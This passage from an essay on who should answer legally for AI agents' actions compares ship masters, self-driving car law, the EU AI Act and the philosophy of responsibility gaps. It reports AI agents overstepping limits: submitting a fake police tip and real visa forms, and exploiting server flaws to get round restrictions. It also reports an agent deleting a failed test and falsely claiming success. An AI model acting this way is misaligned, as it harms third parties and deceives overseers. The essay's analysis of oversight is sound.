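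The best candidate for master is therefore whoever approved the limits of the test. Masters of conventional ships do something similar when they write standing orders, which tell the officer of the watch what to do and when to call while the master is asleep. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A careful person could have spotted that omission, because software that performs tasks on random webpages will eventually come across a form. According to Park's summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures.

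Better instructions would not have been enough, though. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers models that exploited software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers, and models that got around restrictions on data. The company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. Blocking the agents' access to the real site would have been more dependable than instructing them to stay off it.

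Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. An engineer running one test could not have ordered that. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and the company seems the right target. An individual might deserve some blame for the omission in the instructions, but hardly any for failing to notice one form among so many transcripts.

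### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

| | Ships | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Deck officers need certificates, and the MASS Code recommends equivalent qualifications for remote operators | Supervisors generally need none |
| Registration | Each ship has a flag state | Most agents appear on no public register, and one program can run as thousands of copies |
| Command | One master at a time | A user, an employer, a developer and even other agents may all influence what an agent does |
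| Numbers | A few ships per operator, so far | Dozens or thousands of agents per supervisor |
| Time to react | Often minutes | Often seconds, unless the system makes the agent wait |
| Discovery of harm | Usually the same day | Sometimes months later |

The biggest problem is the number of actions to supervise. Suppose an engineer supervises 50 agents that each act every ten seconds, which makes 18,000 actions an hour. If a filter sends 1 per cent of these to the engineer for approval, the engineer gets 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches every harmful action, only about two of those 180 requests should be refused. Most people would soon approve by habit, so a court would learn little from a record that a human had clicked "approve".

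A supervisor also often relies on the agent's own account of its work, which can be false. An agent can fail at a task, as a ship's radar can fail to detect a boat, but it can also report in writing that the task was done. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2 per cent. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. At that rate, a supervisor who receives 50 such reports a day gets about one that is seriously misleading.

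The lack of qualifications for supervising AI agents need not stop courts from judging supervisors. Britain requires no licence to take most private pleasure boats to sea, but their skippers must still follow the collision rules, and a court can ask what a reasonable skipper would have done. Courts could ask the same about a supervisor of AI agents, but nobody knows yet what reasonable supervision looks like. After nearly two centuries of steamship collisions, judges know roughly what a lookout should notice. They have no comparable experience with people approving changes to a million lines of code.

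Agents are easier to supervise than ships in one respect, because their actions can usually be delayed. A ship making 14 knots keeps moving while its master thinks, and stopping it in traffic creates a new danger. A company whose agent proposes to transfer £50,000 can usually wait until Monday to decide. It can therefore give its supervisors time that a master at sea may lack, by blocking certain actions until a person has examined them.

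This is most practical for money. Many companies already require two people to approve a large payment, and an agent can prepare the payment without being able to send it. Code is also fairly easy to hold back, because programmers can test a change and undo it before customers depend on it. Websites are harder, because a form goes to a stranger the moment the agent submits it, and the supervisor may not be able to get it back. An employer who wants a named person to be responsible for an agent's actions on websites should start with a short list of sites and actions, and block everything else.

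Divided command is harder to fix. A customer may give instructions to a retailer's agent, which runs on a developer's model and starts further agents to do parts of the job. Each person may assume that somebody else is watching, much as the master and pilot did on the Misje Verde. The maritime rule of one master at a time would help, but only if the companies agreed in advance who would be in charge and recorded every handover.

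### Two road settlements and a plea in Arizona

For self-driving cars, Britain's Parliament has chosen almost the opposite of the maritime approach. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the "user-in-charge", the person in a position to take control, a general immunity for how an authorised car drives itself. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user can still be prosecuted for being drunk. It also does not cover someone who deliberately interferes with the car's equipment to make its self-driving feature run where it is not authorised.

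The Act gives the user time to respond to a demand to take over. A user who has just taken over is also immune from liability for something the car did while driving itself, provided that they then drive as carefully as anyone reasonably could. This prevents a company from making a driver responsible for a crash by handing back control two seconds before it. The defendant has to prove that the immunity applies, so the car's records will matter a great deal. Neither the MASS Code nor the law on AI agents has an equivalent rule on handovers.

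39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle breaks traffic rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A vehicle designed to travel with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator.

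The Act mostly imposes regulatory penalties on the authorised company rather than making it guilty of careless driving, so SHMA, another law firm, goes a little too far in calling the company "primarily responsible" for the offences from which the user is immune. The company does commit an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the punishment is heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

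Most of this has not yet been implemented. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (February 2026) described what companies could expect from secondary legislation, and the government aims for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving still requires a named person, but gives that person a much smaller job than a ship's master has. This "technical supervisor" can switch off a driverless vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, but need not watch the road continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue lawfully, it must stop safely, alert the supervisor and send enough data for a decision. The supervisor must respond to the vehicle's signals and contact any passengers after such a stop. A 2022 regulation required supervisors to have technical training and a driving licence, among other things.

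This is probably the best model for supervising AI agents, because the supervisor has to decide only when a decision is needed and the vehicle can wait for the answer. A supervisor who caused a death by approving a manoeuvre without looking at the pictures could still be guilty of negligent homicide under the ordinary criminal code. But prosecutors would be examining a specific act rather than imperfect attention over eight hours.

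Neither arrangement was in place in the Uber case in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the duties of an ordinary driver even though the car was driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Vasquez's lapse was serious, but the car gave her almost no help. The NTSB found that Uber's software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez was legally responsible and could steer and brake, but the car's alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be useful.

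The British Act would not have protected her either, because its immunity applies only in authorised vehicles and hers was a test car. This matters for AI agents because new systems are least reliable while companies are testing them, which is when an individual supervisor is most likely to be treated as an ordinary driver. The Philadelphia tip also came from a test.

### Human oversight in the EU and elsewhere

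The European Union's AI Act comes closest to applying the maritime bargain to AI in general. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

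A master would recognise most of this, but the Act does not require a single person to be in command at each moment, and it does not make the overseer criminally responsible if something goes wrong. It relies mainly on penalties against the companies that make and use the systems. It also sets no maximum number of systems per person, so an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer and then give that person far too many to watch.

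These articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in annex III, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope.

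Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that rewrites a retailer's stock software would not. A general-purpose agent may do both harmless and high-risk work on the same day.

Some newer rules address AI agents directly. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, decide which actions need human approval, check that the approval is still meaningful, and divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved. This advice is sensible, but the framework creates no offence and sets no qualification for supervisors.

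The American government has focused on companies. Cross reports that after Anthropic's October disclosures, a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive for AI firms to secure their systems. Prompt disclosure would have addressed the Philadelphia police's main complaint, but it would not have made clear to Anthropic's staff which of them was in charge of the test.

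### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that naming a supervisor cannot solve the underlying problem. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do. Holding them responsible would then be unfair, but the machine cannot be responsible either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

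John Danaher made a related argument about punishment in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). People want to punish whoever deserves it when someone is harmed. If a robot caused the harm, there may be no one suitable to punish, because the robot cannot deserve punishment and the humans behind it may have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher warned that people might then punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

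Matthias's argument is weaker against negligence than it first appears, because the law rarely requires a defendant to have predicted exactly what happened. A dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing which child it will bite. Similarly, Anthropic could have foreseen that its model might submit a form to a stranger's website, even though nobody could have predicted a tip about a particular murder in Philadelphia. If such a form had caused a death, prosecutors could have asked who should have prevented that kind of mistake.

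The argument is much stronger for crimes that require knowledge or intent, such as fraud or Pennsylvania's offence of giving the police fictitious information. If an agent deceives a customer to meet a sales target, and nobody asked it to or knew, the customer has lost money through conduct that would be a crime if a salesperson had done it. But there may be no human who had the guilty mind that fraud requires. This problem arises less often with a ship's master, because the main charges after a collision depend on carelessness.

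Sven Nyholm replies to Matthias in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that automated cars act under human supervision and for human purposes, so responsibility can rest with the humans who direct them. These humans are in a similar position to an employer with a new member of staff. The argument works well if the supervisor can direct the system, but it is less convincing for an engineer who supervises 50 agents and receives a request every 20 seconds.

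Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the ways we hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such technology. That may be true of everyday morality, where people can apologise, explain or promise to do better. Criminal courts are less flexible, and they should not let prosecutors prove less because a machine was involved.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. Some decisions leave a person carrying blame or guilt whatever they choose, and handing the decision to a machine can spare them that. At sea, this argument fits the operator who had to choose between two endangered vessels better than it fits the manager who chose how many ships to assign. It would be dangerous to let a company claim this benefit for decisions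 it delegated mainly to save money.

There is also the "problem of many hands", which Porter and colleagues think AI makes worse. So many people influence how a complex system behaves that it is very hard to fairly hold any one of them responsible. This problem is easier to reduce than Matthias's, because better records and clearer roles can show who made each decision.

### How people divide blame

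Jurors' instincts may matter as much as philosophical arguments about blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers warned that juries might therefore do too little about faulty automation.

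This supports Elish's worry about moral crumple zones, since in most serious accidents with supervised software, the machine will make a mistake and a human will fail to correct it. If a prosecutor charges only the supervisor, a jury may be quite willing to convict.

The evidence is mixed. Liu and Du (2022) found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* that participants blamed the automation and its creators more than the human for a crash that the human and the automation had caused together. The wording of the story, or people's familiarity with automation, could explain the difference. Lima and colleagues (2021) found in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* that people wanted to punish AI systems even though they doubted that punishment would achieve its usual purposes. That fits Danaher's prediction fairly well.

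The participants in these experiments read short descriptions and gave ratings that could not send anyone to prison, whereas jurors hear days of evidence, listen to legal directions and discuss the case with one another. The experiments are still a good reason to show a jury the whole chain of decisions. If the only video in the trial shows a supervisor looking at a phone, jurors may never seriously consider the manager who chose how many agents that supervisor had to watch.

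### The case for naming a person

An engineer is more likely to ask what an AI agent can access, refuse it an unsafe permission or stop a test if they are its named supervisor and may personally have to answer for its actions. If nobody is named, everyone involved can assume that somebody else has checked. Naming a supervisor also gives police, customers and colleagues someone to contact while there is still time to limit the damage.

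Outside shipping, British banks have had to identify the senior managers responsible for particular areas since 2016, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure a supplier was ready.

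These were regulatory fines, not criminal sentences, but Abarca was a sound choice of person to hold responsible. He had months, a senior position and the authority to ask harder questions, rather than seconds to catch a software error. A company that uses AI agents to handle money should name someone at that level as responsible, not only the junior employee who approves the payments.

Naming a person as responsible for AI agents is fair only if their employer equips them to supervise those agents. A supervisor who gets none of the necessary support is mostly a scapegoat. Supervisors need training on the particular system, independent evidence of what the agents did, enough time for each decision, and the power to refuse more agents without losing their job. They also need a stop button that works even if an agent is in the middle of a task or has started other agents.

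### The case for holding the company responsible

The company decides how many agents to run, which model to use and what the agents can access. It keeps the logs and earns the profit. It can also change every copy of an agent at once, whereas a supervisor may be able to stop only one. These are good reasons to make the company the main defendant when the harm came from how the whole system worked.

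Existing law makes this difficult for crimes that require knowledge, because a court usually has to find a person in the company who had that knowledge. Britain has dealt with a similar problem by creating offences of failing to prevent crime. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be guilty if an employee or another associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. An AI agent is not an associated person and cannot commit fraud in the legal sense. Parliament could create a separate offence for companies whose AI agents cause serious harm by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it knowingly.

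Such an offence would need a defence of reasonable care, like the one that British law gives shipowners accused of breaking the collision rules. The defence should depend on records made before the harm, such as test results, permissions and earlier warnings. A company that deleted its logs, or never kept any, would struggle to prove reasonable care. The law should also protect companies that look for problems and report them. Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip after searching its own transcripts, and a rule that punished Anthropic more severely than a company that never looked would discourage such searches.

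The shipping cases also show a weakness in relying on company liability alone. The people who made a dangerous decision may have left, been promoted or been unaffected by the fine. A start-up with ten employees and no assets may close rather than pay. A supervisor who knows that only the company can be found guilty also has less to fear from ignoring a clear alert.

### Combining the two

The better arrangement gives each person or company responsibility for the decisions it could actually make:

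| Who | Should answer for | Needs in return |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Ignoring a clear alert, approving a dangerous action without looking at it, or disabling a control | Training, time, independent evidence and the power to stop or refuse |
| Senior manager | The number of agents per supervisor, their permissions and the response to known problems | Written responsibilities, a budget and honest reports of near misses |
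| Company using the agents | Serious harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and failure to report it | A defence of reasonable care, and accurate information from the developer |
| Developer | Concealing dangerous faults or making false claims about safety | Reports from users when something goes wrong |

Prosecutors should bring criminal charges only for serious harm or deliberate concealment. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder calls for a report, an apology and better controls. If an agent that managed a hospital's drug orders changed a dose and killed a patient, investigators using the same table would focus on a supervisor who approved the change unread, a manager who knew that approvals took two seconds on average, or a developer who hid a fault.

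Evidence like the two-second average should decide whether the supervisor had a real chance. A company could easily measure this average. It could also insert harmless test requests that ought to be refused and count how many supervisors approve them. If nearly all of them do, the company knows its human check does not work.

The arrangement works less well for a private person who runs an agent at home. That person is the supervisor, the manager and the organisation, and may not know what the agent can do. Responsibility should depend heavily on what the developer told them and how the product worked as sold. Someone who deliberately removes the product's safety limits is in a different position, much like the user who interferes with a self-driving car's equipment under the British Act.

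Companies could adopt the most useful part of the maritime arrangement without waiting for legislation. Before an agent starts work that could seriously harm someone, the company would record who is in command, what the agent may do without asking, and how that person can stop it. Another person could take over only after being briefed and explicitly accepting the role. The record would stop the company from waiting until after an accident to decide who had been in command, though it would not prove anyone guilty.
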